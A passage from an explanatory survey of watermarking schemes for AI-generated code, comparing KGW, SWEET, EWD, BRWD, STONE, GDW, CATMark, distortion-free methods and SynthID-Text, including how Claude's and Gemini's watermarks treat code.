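All four also need the green-list key. The model's provider has the key and the model, so it can run any of them, but it may not know which prompt led to a program that turns up elsewhere. It could search its stored conversations for the prompt, but the right conversation would usually contain the program too, so the provider wouldn't need a watermark.

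A school can supply the prompt more easily than most detectors can, because it set the assignment. A student may have reworded the task or added a draft, but the assignment text should still give better entropy estimates than a generic prompt. However, the school lacks the key and, for a commercial model, the parameters. A site that hosts code has neither the prompts nor an easy way to tell which model wrote a file. With SWEET, it would have to run a separate language model for each provider it wanted to check, whereas with KGW it would only have to repeat the hashing with each key.

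According to *DHMark* (2026), an outsider can either obtain the secret key or ask the provider to run the test. Cryptography can make the second option more trustworthy. *PVMark* (2025) lets a provider prove that it ran the detector correctly without revealing the key. With *VOW* (2026), an outside checker sends each pair of context and token in disguised form, and the provider returns what the checker needs to work out the colours. This hides the text from the provider and the key from the checker.

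An entropy threshold would complicate both. A proof for SWEET would have to cover a run of the language model as well as the hashing, which would presumably take far more computation. VOW's disguised pairs aren't enough to compute entropy, which depends on the whole preceding text, so the checker would need its own copy of the model or would have to reveal the text. Newer schemes with adaptive thresholds don't necessarily avoid this, since the detector in *CATMark* (2025) also computes the model's logits.

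The public could run KGW's or STELA's detector on an ordinary computer if the provider released the key, but releasing it would help people forge the watermark. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* proposes a compromise with two keys, one used by a public detector and one that stays private. The public detector helped attackers remove the watermark only when they made few edits, because rewording the text already worked well without it. It also let them forge the watermark, but the provider could recognise the forgeries with the private key.

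## Is a fixed entropy threshold the best rule?

In SWEET, a token just above the entropy threshold gets the full bias and counts as much in detection as one the model could choose freely, while a token just below it gets no bias and isn't counted. Some later researchers change only the detector, so that it makes better use of the marked text. Others doubt that entropy shows which tokens in a program can be changed safely.

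### Weighting tokens by entropy

EWD, the detector from *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, gives each token a weight that grows with its entropy. It uses KGW's spike entropy S, which has a minimum C₀ when the model is certain of the next token. The simplest weight is W = S − C₀, so a forced token has a weight of zero. The z-score takes the same weighted form as STELA's,

z = (Σ Wₜgₜ − γ Σ Wₜ) / √(γ(1 − γ) Σ Wₜ²),

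where gₜ is again 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. If every weight is 1, this is KGW's formula. If the weights are 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, it is SWEET's.

The expected z-score is highest when each token's weight is proportional to its surplus, the amount by which its chance of being green exceeds γ. KGW's lower bound on this surplus is a constant times S − C₀, so EWD's weights would be ideal if the bound were exact.

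In the made-up program of 60 tokens with four kinds of position, the best threshold gave an expected z-score of 2.88. EWD's weights would give 2.95 and ideal weights 2.98, so weights add little to a well-chosen threshold. But a threshold of 2 nats gave only 2.15 for the same program, and EWD avoids the risk of a poor choice because it doesn't use a threshold.

In a harder case from the paper, a simulated text has 200 tokens, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. Its average spike entropy is 0.608, compared with 0.807 in KGW's news texts, and the lowest possible value is 0.568. SWEET's rule keeps only 24 tokens. The table shows the results at a z-score threshold of 2, where all three detectors have a theoretical false positive rate of 2.28%.

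| Detector | Expected green total | Total needed | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KGW | 107.1 | 114.1 | 84.1% |
| SWEET | 17.5 | 17.0 | 41.7% |
| EWD | 5.79 | 5.55 | 33.4% |

EWD's totals are small because they add up weights rather than tokens. The true miss rates are probably lower than these figures, even though the paper describes them as minimums. The paper computes the expected totals from KGW's lower bound on green tokens, so the true totals are probably higher. The ranking is therefore more useful than the percentages.

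The experiments on StarCoder's programs varied only the detector, so they isolate the detection half of SWEET. The table shows the share of marked programs that each detector caught when given the original prompts.

| Detector | HumanEval, 1% false positives | HumanEval, 5% | MBPP, 1% | MBPP, 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KGW | 33.1% | 41.4% | 11.5% | 34.8% |
| SWEET | 45.5% | 66.7% | 40.9% | 65.0% |
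| EWD | 46.6% | 69.2% | 56.7% | 74.4% |

Most of the improvement on HumanEval comes from ignoring forced tokens, which SWEET already does. EWD's lead over SWEET there is small and could be chance, since the benchmark has only 164 problems. On MBPP the lead is larger, especially at the stricter false positive rate. Two other families of weight functions, one steeper at low entropies and the other steeper at high entropies, also beat SWEET's cutoff, so the exact shape doesn't seem critical. On news text and basketball reports, all three detectors caught nearly all the watermarked text.

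EWD needs the same model and prompt as SWEET's detector, and it can't repair a program that the watermark has already broken.

### When a forced token is strong evidence

Weighting tokens by entropy treats a forced token as carrying no information. Huang, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *Low-Entropy Watermark Detection via Bayes' Rule Derived Detector* that this is wrong when the model writes something other than the expected token.

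In the earlier case of a red favourite with a probability of 0.99, a δ of 2 raises the chance of a green token from 0.5% to 3.6%, so a green token there is about seven times as likely in marked text as in unmarked text. At a completely free position, it is only 1.76 times as likely. Yet EWD gives the near-certain position about a sixty-fourth of the free position's weight.

Their detector, BRWD, starts from Bayes' rule. The odds that a text has a watermark are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio

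P(text | marked) / P(text | unmarked).

The prior odds are the same for every text, so only the ratio matters for ranking them. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens. Let aₜ be the total probability of the green tokens at position t before the bias. The soft rule multiplies a green token's probability by e^δ and then divides every probability by 1 + aₜ(e^δ − 1). The score is therefore

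Σₜ [δgₜ − ln(1 + aₜ(e^δ − 1))].

The table gives the contribution of a single token when δ is 2.

| Position | Total green probability | Score if green | Score if red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red favourite at 0.99 | 0.005 | +1.97 | −0.03 |
| Completely free | 0.5 | +0.57 | −1.43 |
| Green favourite at 0.99 | 0.995 | +0.004 | −2.00 |

The score barely changes when the model writes the expected token, whatever the token's colour. This serves the same purpose as SWEET's threshold, without a cutoff. An unexpected token can change the score by up to 2.

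Replacing a near-certain red token with a green one often introduces a bug, so some of the strongest signals of the watermark come from code it has broken. BRWD's advantage may therefore be smaller on code that passes its tests.

Huang and colleagues prove that their detector catches at least as many marked texts as any other with the same false positive rate, given the model and the prompt. The result is essentially the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem about likelihood ratios. Their proof assumes that unmarked text follows the model's probabilities, which human writing doesn't. A person who writes an unusual token may get a score of +1.97 by luck. The published formula also leaves out the temperature, although the experiments sampled code at a temperature of 0.2. If the detector left it out too, its score wasn't the exact ratio that the lemma requires.

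To see how much the assumption matters, they simulated human code by adding random noise to the logits of Llama-2-7B, choosing the noise so that some of this text was about as unpredictable to the model as real human solutions. At one noise level, marked programs scored 9.2 on average and simulated human ones −7.3, a gap of 16.5. With the true probabilities of the simulated text, the gap would have been 89. The approximation still separates the two groups, but it loses much of the evidence.

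It also removes the simple false positive calculation that comes with a z-score. The spread of BRWD's scores on human text depends on how often the writer chooses tokens to which the model gave low probability, so the operator has to set the threshold on real examples. The operator could instead score the same text under thousands of random keys and count how often one gives a higher score than the real key. The model's probabilities don't change with the key, so this would need only one run of the model.

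The main tests used StarCoder2-7B for code and DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct for GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. Each cell gives the share of marked texts detected at false positive rates of 1% and 5%. "Own detector" means KGW's count for KGW-marked text and SWEET's count for SWEET-marked text.

| Benchmark | Marking | Own detector | EWD | BRWD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
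| HumanEval | KGW | 10.9% / 29.4% | 44.5% / 60.5% | 63.9% / 83.2% |
| HumanEval | SWEET | 32.2% / 49.6% | 38.8% / 54.6% | 58.7% / 83.5% |
| MBPP | KGW | 8.0% / 24.3% | 35.1% / 66.4% | 43.6% / 91.3% |
| MBPP | SWEET | 37.1% / 54.7% | 32.8% / 62.7% | 59.0% / 88.3% |
| GSM8K | KGW | 8.0% / 24.2% | 52.6% / 78.2% | 91.0% / 97.6% |
| GSM8K | SWEET | 57.6% / 75.4% | 40.4% / 70.4% | 92.8% / 99.8% |

These gains are far larger than EWD's over SWEET. EWD did worse than SWEET's count on mathematics watermarked with SWEET, probably because EWD gives some weight to tokens that never received the bias.

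BRWD detects the watermark about equally well whether the model marked every token or only those above the threshold. On HumanEval it caught 83% either way at the looser limit. A better detector therefore weakens one argument for SWEET, that forced tokens obscure the signal. The other argument still holds, because marking fewer tokens protects the program, and with BRWD doing so reduces detection little, if at all.

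BRWD depends heavily on the prompt. At a 1% false positive rate, using a generic prompt lowered its detection rate from 91% to 27% on mathematics and from 64% to 30% on HumanEval, both marked with KGW. It still detected more than EWD in both cases. Renaming half of the variables in MBPP programs removed its lead at the same false positive rate, with BRWD detecting 14.8% and EWD 15.9%. BRWD takes the same time as EWD or SWEET, but its detector also needs the value of δ.

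### Does high entropy mean a safe change?

Even with a better detector, the choice of which tokens to mark remains open. SWEET assumes that a program can tolerate a change wherever the model is uncertain. As Lee and colleagues raised the threshold, names made up a growing share of the marked tokens, which fits this assumption because a name is usually safe to change. But the share of keywords such as `if` and `return` also grew, from 12% to 20%. A higher threshold marks fewer tokens overall but concentrates the bias on names and keywords, and keywords control what the program does.

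*Marking Code Without Breaking It* measured the entropy directly with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The table gives the average for each kind of token, in nats.

| Kind of token | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keywords | 1.58 | 2.81 |
| Names, comments and everything else | 1.11 | 1.98 |
| Types | 1.09 | 1.83 |
| Delimiters | 0.78 | 1.06 |
| Operators | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Whitespace | 0.46 | 0.93 |

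Keywords have an average entropy above 1.2 nats, the highest threshold Lee and colleagues used in their main tests. This makes sense because a keyword often opens a new statement, where the program could go several ways.

High entropy can mean that several continuations are right. A model that starts a loop with `while` instead of `for` can adapt the following lines and still produce a working program. But entropy can also be high when only one continuation is right and the model gives a wrong one similar probability, as can happen when it has to choose between `True` and `False`. An entropy threshold doesn't distinguish these cases, and because the green list is random, it may favor the wrong token in the second.

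### STONE: leave the syntax alone

STONE, the scheme in *Marking Code Without Breaking It*, replaces the entropy threshold with a list of syntax tokens. The list contains keywords, whitespace, types, delimiters and operators. At each step of writing:

1. The model computes its probabilities, and the program draws a candidate token from them.
2. If the candidate is on the syntax list, the program leaves the probabilities alone.
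3. If it isn't, the program adds δ to the logits of the green tokens, as in KGW.
4. The program draws the final token from the resulting probabilities.

The detector ignores every syntax token and computes KGW's z-score from the rest. It needs the key, the tokenizer and the list, but no language model or prompt. Checking the HumanEval+ programs took 4.6 seconds, compared with 34.7 for SWEET and 4.2 for KGW.

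The second draw makes the protection incomplete. After a candidate such as `total`, the bias can still promote a green keyword or bracket, because the green list is drawn from the whole vocabulary. When the candidate is syntax, the final token may still be a name chosen without the bias, and the detector will count it anyway. If names and syntax each have half of the probability at a position, roughly half of the names written there carry no watermark.

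The tests used a temperature of 1 and γ = 0.5, with δ = 1 on MBPP+ and 0.5 on the others. The correctness score comes from pass@k.

| Benchmark | SWEET correctness | STONE correctness | SWEET AUROC | STONE AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP+ | 0.502 | 0.571 | 0.867 | 0.982 |
| HumanEval+ | 0.574 | 0.587 | 0.710 | 0.777 |
| C++ | 0.584 | 0.622 | 0.641 | 0.729 |
| Java | 0.413 | 0.445 | 0.580 | 0.721 |

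STONE scored higher on both measures in every row, and its correctness score was 7.6% higher than SWEET's on average. With Llama-3.1-8B, it also beat SWEET on both Python benchmarks, although EWD had a slightly higher detection AUROC on HumanEval+ (0.755 against STONE's 0.741).

However, the watermarks were very weak. With δ = 0.5, even a completely free position is green only 62% of the time, which explains the low AUROCs outside MBPP+. The main comparison also gives no score for unmarked code, so it doesn't show how much either method damaged the code.

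The entropy table also makes the explanation for SWEET's losses look clearer than it is. In SWEET's best configuration on HumanEval+, only 12.6% of the marked tokens were syntax, mostly delimiters and whitespace rather than keywords. STONE also would not have prevented the best-known failure, in which KGW replaced `sum` with the undefined `mean`, because both are names and STONE would bias that choice.

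STONE also puts the whole watermark in tokens that are easy to edit. When GPT-4o paraphrased the HumanEval+ programs, STONE's AUROC fell from 0.777 to 0.600 and SWEET's from 0.710 to 0.563. The paper concedes that someone who knows the method could rename all the variables and delete the comments.

### Using the grammar to set the bias

Yu and colleagues object that leaving out all syntax tokens discards usable evidence. Their grammar-driven watermark, GDW, published in July 2026, marks both groups but with different strengths:

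1. The program rebuilds KGW's green list from the previous token.
2. A parser reads the code so far and works out which tokens could come next without breaking the grammar. A table computed in advance makes this lookup fast.
3. The program adds δ to green tokens that are grammatically valid and belong to the syntax, such as keywords, operators and brackets.
4. It adds λδ, with λ = 2, to green tokens that are valid and carry content, such as names and numbers.
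5. All other logits stay as they are.

The parser has to allow for tokens that end in the middle of a word. After `return`, for example, the next token might start an expression or turn the keyword into the name `return_value`, so GDW accepts both. GDW only stops the watermark from promoting invalid tokens and doesn't ban them.

The detector uses the same weighted z-score as EWD, with a weight of 1 for syntax tokens and 2 for content tokens. It doesn't need the language model, the prompt or the parser.

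Yu and colleagues summarize each method's curve of F1 against pass@1 with a score called AUTC, which is the average F1, at a 1% false positive rate, over the range of pass@1 that all the methods reached. The table shows AUTC for HumanEval.

| Model and decoding | KGW | SWEET | EWD | STONE | GDW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, sampling | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.771 | 0.666 | 0.811 |
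| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, beam search | 0.832 | 0.742 | 0.774 | 0.677 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3-4B, sampling | 0.714 | 0.766 | 0.796 | 0.666 | 0.830 |
| Qwen3-4B, beam search | 0.815 | 0.756 | 0.831 | 0.671 | 0.847 |
| StarCoder2-3B, sampling | 0.691 | 0.722 | 0.712 | 0.681 | 0.743 |
| StarCoder2-3B, beam search | 0.848 | 0.743 | 0.795 | 0.686 | 0.862 |

GDW had the highest score in every test, including those on MBPP+, Java and Go. Its lead over SWEET on HumanEval was 0.02 to 0.06 with sampling and 0.09 to 0.12 with beam search. But with beam search, plain KGW scored nearly as high as GDW, so most of the larger lead comes from SWEET scoring poorly rather than from the grammar.

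EWD scores text that KGW has marked, so the difference between those two columns is due to the detector. In four of the six Python tests with beam search, EWD did worse than KGW's simple count. Beam search can choose a path because it leads to a run of forced green tokens, and entropy weights discard that evidence.

These tests put SWEET at a disadvantage because Yu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 nats for every model, although the best threshold varies between models. The average score also covers a very wide range of pass@1 values. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B with sampling on HumanEval, the range was 39% down to 8%, so much of the score reflects watermarks that break most programs.

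Yu and colleagues' results for STONE contradict the STONE paper. STONE came last in nearly all their Python tests, with scores between 0.666 and 0.686. A detector can score 0.667 by flagging every text, so the watermark seems almost undetectable, although a real 1% limit on false positives would rule out flagging everything. They suggest that STONE has too few tokens to mark. Temperature may also matter, since they sampled at 0.1 and the STONE paper sampled at 1, where names have far more alternatives.

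With StarCoder2-3B and beam search on HumanEval, the full GDW method scored 0.860. The score fell to 0.832 without the weighted detector, 0.817 without the grammar check, and 0.800 without any distinction between syntax and content. In another test, raising λ from 2 to 5 lowered the score from 0.942 to 0.897, so doubling the bias on names seems to be enough.

GDW slows generation by 14%, compared with 5% for SWEET, mostly because of the parser. It also needs a grammar for each programming language. Grammar has the same weakness as STONE's list. `mean` is a valid token after `return`, and because it is a name, it would get the doubled bias if it were green. *SynMark* (2026) also adapts the bias to syntax, but its watermark carries a message of several bits.

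### CATMark: a threshold that moves

A parser is of little use when a chatbot mixes code with explanations, since prose has no such grammar. A fixed entropy threshold also struggles with mixed text, because a value that suits one kind of writing may mark too much or too little of another. *CATMark* (context-aware threshold watermarking) lets the threshold change as the model writes:

1. The model computes its logits, and the program computes the entropy.
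2. The program compares the predicted probabilities with those of the categories it has built up so far, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If the closest category is within 2 nats, the position joins it. Otherwise it starts a new one.
3. The program adds the entropy to that category's history and computes the average, μ.
4. If the history has more than five entries, the threshold is the value that a share e^−μ of them don't exceed. With five or fewer, it is zero.
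5. If the entropy is above the threshold, the program applies KGW's bias.

In a category with an average entropy of 0.1 nats, e^−μ is 0.90, so the program marks roughly the top tenth of positions. With an average of 1 nat, it marks about the top 63%.

The detector doesn't have the categories, so it applies the same formula once to the whole text to get a single threshold. It then weights the remaining tokens by entropy, as EWD does. It will therefore count some tokens that the model didn't mark, which weakens the evidence.

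In the tests, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct was prompted to write Python functions with comments, with the watermark set to γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. "Caught" is the detection rate at a false positive rate below 5%.

| Method | HumanEval pass@1 | AUROC | Caught | MBPP pass@1 | AUROC | Caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KGW | 74.4% | 0.734 | 21.3% | 50.5% | 0.581 | 10.4% |
| SWEET, τ = 0.6 | 81.1% | 0.945 | 67.7% | 50.9% | 0.917 | 65.8% |
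| SWEET, τ = 1.2 | 82.3% | 0.893 | 43.9% | 51.5% | 0.803 | 33.4% |
| EWD | 74.6% | 0.964 | 81.7% | 50.5% | 0.925 | 64.4% |
| CATMark | 82.3% | 0.970 | 82.9% | 51.6% | 0.934 | 67.2% |

CATMark kept as many programs working as SWEET with its higher threshold and was easier to detect than SWEET with its lower threshold, without anyone having to tune a threshold for each task. On competition mathematics, it solved 71.6% of the problems and its detector caught 99.0% of the answers, compared with 70.0% and 96.6% for the better SWEET setting.

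Much of the improvement in detection may come from the weights rather than the moving threshold. EWD, which has no threshold, detected almost as many HumanEval programs as CATMark did. Running the weighted detector on text marked with SWEET would separate the two effects, but the comparison doesn't include that test.

CATMark's largest gain in quality over SWEET was on 500 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, where a model acting as judge accepted 97.5% of CATMark's answers and 92.4% of SWEET's at either threshold. This gain is also the hardest to interpret. If marking fewer tokens explained it, SWEET's scores should have differed between the two thresholds. The study includes no score for the unmarked model, so it is unclear how many answers were rejected because of the watermark.

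CATMark's theorem doesn't help much either. According to the theorem, leaving out a token raises a lower bound on the z-score if the token's spike entropy is below γ + (1 − γ)e^−δ. With the modulus from KGW's theorem, this threshold is exactly the minimum spike entropy, so no token can be below it. CATMark's proof uses a larger modulus, and some tokens then meet the condition only because the larger modulus loosens the bound.

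The categories may also leave some forced tokens unprotected. If the model is almost certain of one token at one position and a different token at another, the two distributions are far apart in KL divergence. Each may therefore start its own category, and the threshold in a new category is zero. Pass@1 is high at δ = 2, so this probably does little harm there, but a stronger bias could do more.

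CATMark generates text about 6% more slowly than SWEET and 10% more slowly than KGW, but its detector takes about as long as SWEET's. Someone also has to choose the formula for its threshold. Two of the three alternatives in the paper worked almost as well on HumanEval, but the third, which replaced e^−μ with 1/μ, left the watermark undetectable.

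## Do other watermarks, including those now in use, work better on code?

SWEET and most of its successors still add a bias to green tokens, so they may share a weakness that the main alternative, a distortion-free watermark, avoids. A distortion-free watermark leaves the next-token distribution unchanged when averaged over the secret key, so on average it shouldn't break more programs than ordinary sampling does. However, the distortion-free baseline that Lee and colleagues tested on code was very hard to detect.

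### Maximal coupling: a green list without the bias

The scheme from Xie and colleagues is the easiest to compare with KGW because it keeps the green list. Each step of writing goes like this:

1. The program hashes the previous tokens with the key to get a green list and a pseudorandom number ζ (zeta) between 0 and 1.
2. It adds up the model's probabilities for all the green tokens. Call the total a.
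3. If ζ is at most a, it draws a green token in proportion to the original probabilities. Otherwise, it draws a red token in the same way.

Suppose four words might follow "So long and thanks for", and only "the" and "that" are green. Their probabilities are 0.33 and 0.08, so a, their sum, is 0.41. The program writes a green word 41% of the time and chooses "the" in 0.33/0.41 of those cases, so the chance of "the" is still 0.33. The name refers to a technique from probability theory that makes two random draws agree as often as possible. Here, one draw is from the model's full distribution and the other is from the green tokens only.

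Counting green tokens is now useless, because marked text has no more of them than unmarked text. The evidence is in ζ, which the detector can recompute from the preceding tokens. If the program wrote a green token, ζ must be between 0 and a, and if it wrote a red one, ζ must be between a and 1. For a writer without the key, ζ can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The detector can therefore score each green token as ζ and each red token as 1 − ζ. Unmarked text has an average score of 0.5, and the watermark lowers the expected score at each position by

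a(1 − a).

That is 0.25 when the green tokens have half of the probability. When one token has a probability of 0.99 and the lists split the remaining probability equally, a is 0.995 or 0.005, and the score falls by only 0.005. The table shows how many tokens the detector needs for an expected score 4 standard deviations from the unmarked average. The KGW column repeats the lengths for γ = 0.5 and δ = 2.

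| Probability of the favourite | KGW | Maximal coupling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No favourite | 28 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 215 | 590 |
| 0.99 | 13,000 | 54,000 |

Maximal coupling needs less text than KGW where the model has a free choice, but about four times as much where the model is nearly certain. KGW gets its extra evidence there from unlikely green tokens, which in code are often bugs. A distortion-free watermark can't do this, because if the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the program must write that token 99% of the time on average, whatever the key. If the probability is 1, the program writes the token for every value of ζ, so the text contains no information about ζ.

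Averaging the scores doesn't use all the evidence. When the program writes an unlikely red token although a is 0.995, ζ must be above 0.995, which would happen by chance only once in 200 times. So Xie and colleagues also tried higher criticism, a test for an excess of such extreme values. In theory, it can detect the watermark in some long texts where the simple sum fails, even without the model's probabilities. But in their simulations, the sum often did better when there were few tokens, as there are in most functions.

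Maximal coupling does protect programs. In the earlier choice between a right token with a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one with 0.2, an unlucky green list cut the chance of the right token from 99.9% to 4% at a temperature of 0.2. Maximal coupling applied to the final probabilities keeps that chance at 99.9%, averaged over keys.

With a fixed key, though, if ζ favours the wrong token after a common line of code, the generated code will contain the same mistake every time that line appears. Good average behaviour across keys does little to help a user whose provider uses only one.

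### HeavyWater and SimplexWater

Tsur and colleagues looked for the best distortion-free watermark at low entropy. In their framework, the hash gives a pseudorandom seed, and a table gives each token a score for each seed. The program uses the seed to choose tokens so that high-scoring ones come up as often as possible, while every token keeps its original probability on average over the seeds. The detector averages the tokens' scores and, like KGW's, doesn't need the language model.

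They optimise for the worst case. They consider all positions where the most likely token has a probability of at most λ, with λ at least 0.5, and maximise the smallest difference between the expected scores of marked and unmarked text. The hardest position has two possible tokens, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ.

SimplexWater uses only scores of 0 and 1, like a green list. It takes its table of scores from an error-correcting code, so any two tokens have different scores for about half of the seeds. SimplexWater reaches the largest surplus possible for such scores, which is about (1 − λ)/2 by the paper's theorem.

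That limit seems too low, because ordinary green lists can exceed it. Suppose the likelier token has a probability of 0.9, the only alternative has 0.1, and half of the vocabulary is green. In a quarter of the possible lists, only the alternative is green. The program can write the alternative in 40% of those cases and the likelier token the rest of the time. Averaged over all lists, both tokens keep their original probabilities, but the green share rises from 0.5 to 0.6. That surplus of 0.1 is about twice the theorem's limit of about 0.05.

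With balanced lists, the surplus can't exceed 1 − λ, because the program can choose a token other than the favourite only that often. At λ = 0.9, the surplus is therefore at most 0.1, and a text needs at least 400 tokens for an expected z-score of 4. At λ = 0.99, it needs at least 40,000. KGW with δ = 2 needs about 340 tokens at λ = 0.9, but it also lowers the favourite's probability from 0.9 to 0.83.

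HeavyWater gets more evidence from the same few choices by using scores with many possible values. The program can write the rival when the rival's score is far above the favourite's, so each departure from the favourite adds more evidence. In the two-token case, the surplus is 1 − λ times the rival's average lead over the favourite in the fraction 1 − λ of cases where that lead is largest. Even scores drawn from a bell curve would reduce the 400 tokens to about 260 and the 40,000 to about 11,000. HeavyWater uses a lognormal distribution, which produces very high scores more often.

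Tsur and colleagues tested both watermarks on a code-completion benchmark. With Llama-2-7B, they replaced a green-list watermark (δ = 2) with their own methods and kept the same hashing. The total of −log₁₀ of the p-value rose by up to 250%, enough to turn a p-value of 10⁻² into 10⁻⁷. Distortion also fell, so a better design can provide stronger evidence of a watermark than a green list does, with less distortion.

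The experiments leave some doubt about how useful this is for programmers. They mainly measured p-values and cross-entropy, rather than the share of programs that pass tests. For most watermarks, the p-values came from a normal approximation, which Tsur and colleagues found accurate for 300 tokens. Heavy-tailed scores converge slowly to a normal distribution, so the approximation may be much worse for a function of 57 tokens. Both methods also slowed generation by about 30%, compared with 10% for a green list.

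### How little entropy is enough?

Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, study a stricter requirement. They want a watermark to be undetectable, which means that no efficient program without the key can tell marked outputs from unmarked ones, even after many requests. They also want it to survive editing. Their scheme uses a pseudorandom code, a string of bits that looks random to outsiders but that the key's owner can recognise even after many bits have changed:

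1. For each block of text, the program generates a code and picks a random function that turns every token into a 0 or a 1.
2. At each position, it draws two candidate tokens from the model's probabilities.
3. If the candidates have different bits, it writes the one whose bit matches the next bit of the code.
4. If they have the same bit, it writes one of them at random.

Someone who doesn't know the code sees the model's original distribution. If the model gave the chosen token a probability of at most one half, the two candidates have different bits at least a quarter of the time. The program then always matches the code, and otherwise it does so half of the time, so the overall match rate is at least

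1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8.

A token with a probability of one half has one bit, or 0.69 nats, of what the paper calls empirical entropy. The main theorem requires only a constant, possibly small, share of the tokens in a long enough passage to have at least this much. Earlier schemes with similar robustness needed more entropy per token as the vocabulary grew. The new watermark can also still be detected after just under half of the tokens are replaced at random.

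The proof assumes that learning parity with noise, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard to solve. The problem is to recover a secret from sums of its bits when some of the sums are wrong. To survive many random deletions, the scheme also needs either a code that nobody has yet constructed or an assumption that the errors in the marked text are spread at random. Mazor and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic, because natural language has common phrases in which many neighbouring tokens have low entropy. Another version tolerates a small share of arbitrary edits, but its proof uses a less established assumption. Building a scheme that tolerates many deletions without such conditions is still an open problem.

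A "long enough" passage can also be very long. If a tenth of the tokens have one bit of entropy, the guaranteed match rate for the whole text is only 51.25%. At that rate, a detector given the code would need about 25,600 tokens for an expected z-score of 4. Real match rates may be higher than the guarantee, but the theorem gives little reason to expect detection in a single function.

Some outputs cannot be watermarked by any scheme. If a user asks for one fixed string, a watermark that changes the answer is no longer undetectable, and the unchanged answer contains nothing that could survive an edit. The basic difficulty is therefore low entropy. Green lists make it worse by damaging programs and wasting some of the available evidence.

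### How SynthID-Text chooses a token

The watermark most relevant to current products is SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. It replaces the usual random draw with a knockout tournament. As Dathathri and colleagues describe it, the program hashes the last four tokens with the key and uses the result to give every token in the vocabulary a series of pseudorandom 0s and 1s, one for each round. With three rounds, the tournament works like this:

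1. The program draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities. The same token can appear several times.
2. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher first-round score wins, and ties are settled at random.
3. The four winners meet in new pairs with their second-round scores, and the last two meet with their third-round scores.
4. The program writes the final winner.

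The experiments generally used 30 rounds, which would take more than a billion candidates, so a faster version calculates the resulting probabilities directly. The detector averages the scores of the tokens in the text, using only the key and the tokenizer.

The tournament draws its candidates according to the model's probabilities and uses the scores only to choose among them, so it adds nothing to the logits. If one token is certain, it fills every place and wins whatever its scores are. With two competitors in each match, every token keeps its original probability on average over the random scores. A version with more competitors is easier to detect but loses this property.

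Suppose that in a single round of the tournament, the favourite has a probability of 0.99 and a score of 0, while rivals with a total probability of 0.005 have a score of 1. A match raises the rivals' total to about 0.01, because one of them wins if it appears in either place. KGW with δ = 2 would raise it to 0.036. When the favourite has a score of 1 instead, the tournament lowers the chance of a rival with a score of 0 enough to offset this increase, whereas KGW lowers it too little.

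One round therefore adds little evidence at this position. It raises the average score by only 0.005, compared with 0.25 at a completely free position. Maximal coupling gives the same figures. More rounds add evidence, but each uses up some of the entropy, so later rounds add less.

SynthID-Text can also skip the watermark when the last few tokens have appeared before in the same response. This keeps it from repeatedly favouring the same continuation, but may leave more of a program unmarked than of an essay, because code repeats many short sequences.

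### Claude's watermark and code

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text in its Claude models. Models launched from 2 August 2026 have the watermark from the start, and the company has been adding it to older ones. Anthropic says in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that it doesn't apply the mark where the output has to be exact, such as the token after "2 + 2 =" or places where another term would make a statement false or break a piece of code. Code therefore generally has less watermarking than other text. The mark can still appear where the choice of words is arbitrary, as in comments, and Anthropic expects a negligible effect on the code itself.

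This sounds like SWEET, but Anthropic doesn't mention an entropy threshold, and a tournament wouldn't need one to leave forced tokens unchanged. When a right token and a wrong one are both likely, the choice matters as much to the program as a forced token does, but the tournament can still influence it. The announcement doesn't make clear whether Claude's version has any further protection for code.

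Anthropic also says that the mark is sparser in factual passages, and that detection works poorly on short passages and may also work poorly on text in which Claude has corrected only the grammar. The announcement gives no detection rates for code or any other kind of text.

The watermark covers Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, its chatbot and its interface for developers. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that output from six older models, including Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the mark if the user changes the temperature, top-p or top-k from the default. This could affect code in particular, because programmers often lower the temperature when generating it.

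Most people can't check a text for the mark because detection is in private preview. Access is limited to groups such as regulators, the police, journalists, researchers, and educational organisations, and to selected companies that must verify their own Claude output. Anthropic warns that a positive result doesn't prove Claude was the original author, because Claude may only have translated or edited the text.

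In November 2026, Desyatirikov published an audit of Claude Fable 5.1 made without the key. Desyatirikov found that the preceding digits shifted the model's word choices in a way that a watermark could explain, but the pre-registered decision was inconclusive because the model refused some prompts much more often than others.

### Gemini and other providers

Google added SynthID-Text to its Gemini chatbots in 2024 and believed this to be the first large-scale use of such a watermark, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). Dathathri and colleagues first tested it on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found from users' feedback that it preserved quality. This is strong evidence that the watermark preserves quality in ordinary chat, but an average over all requests could hide a problem in a small category such as short programs.

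Other large companies have promised to mark their output too. GeekWire reports that about 190 organisations signed the European Union's Code of Practice on the subject, but only 82 signed the section on marking. Those 82 include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. A signature doesn't show which watermark a company uses, or how well it works on code.

### Does EU law require a watermark in code?

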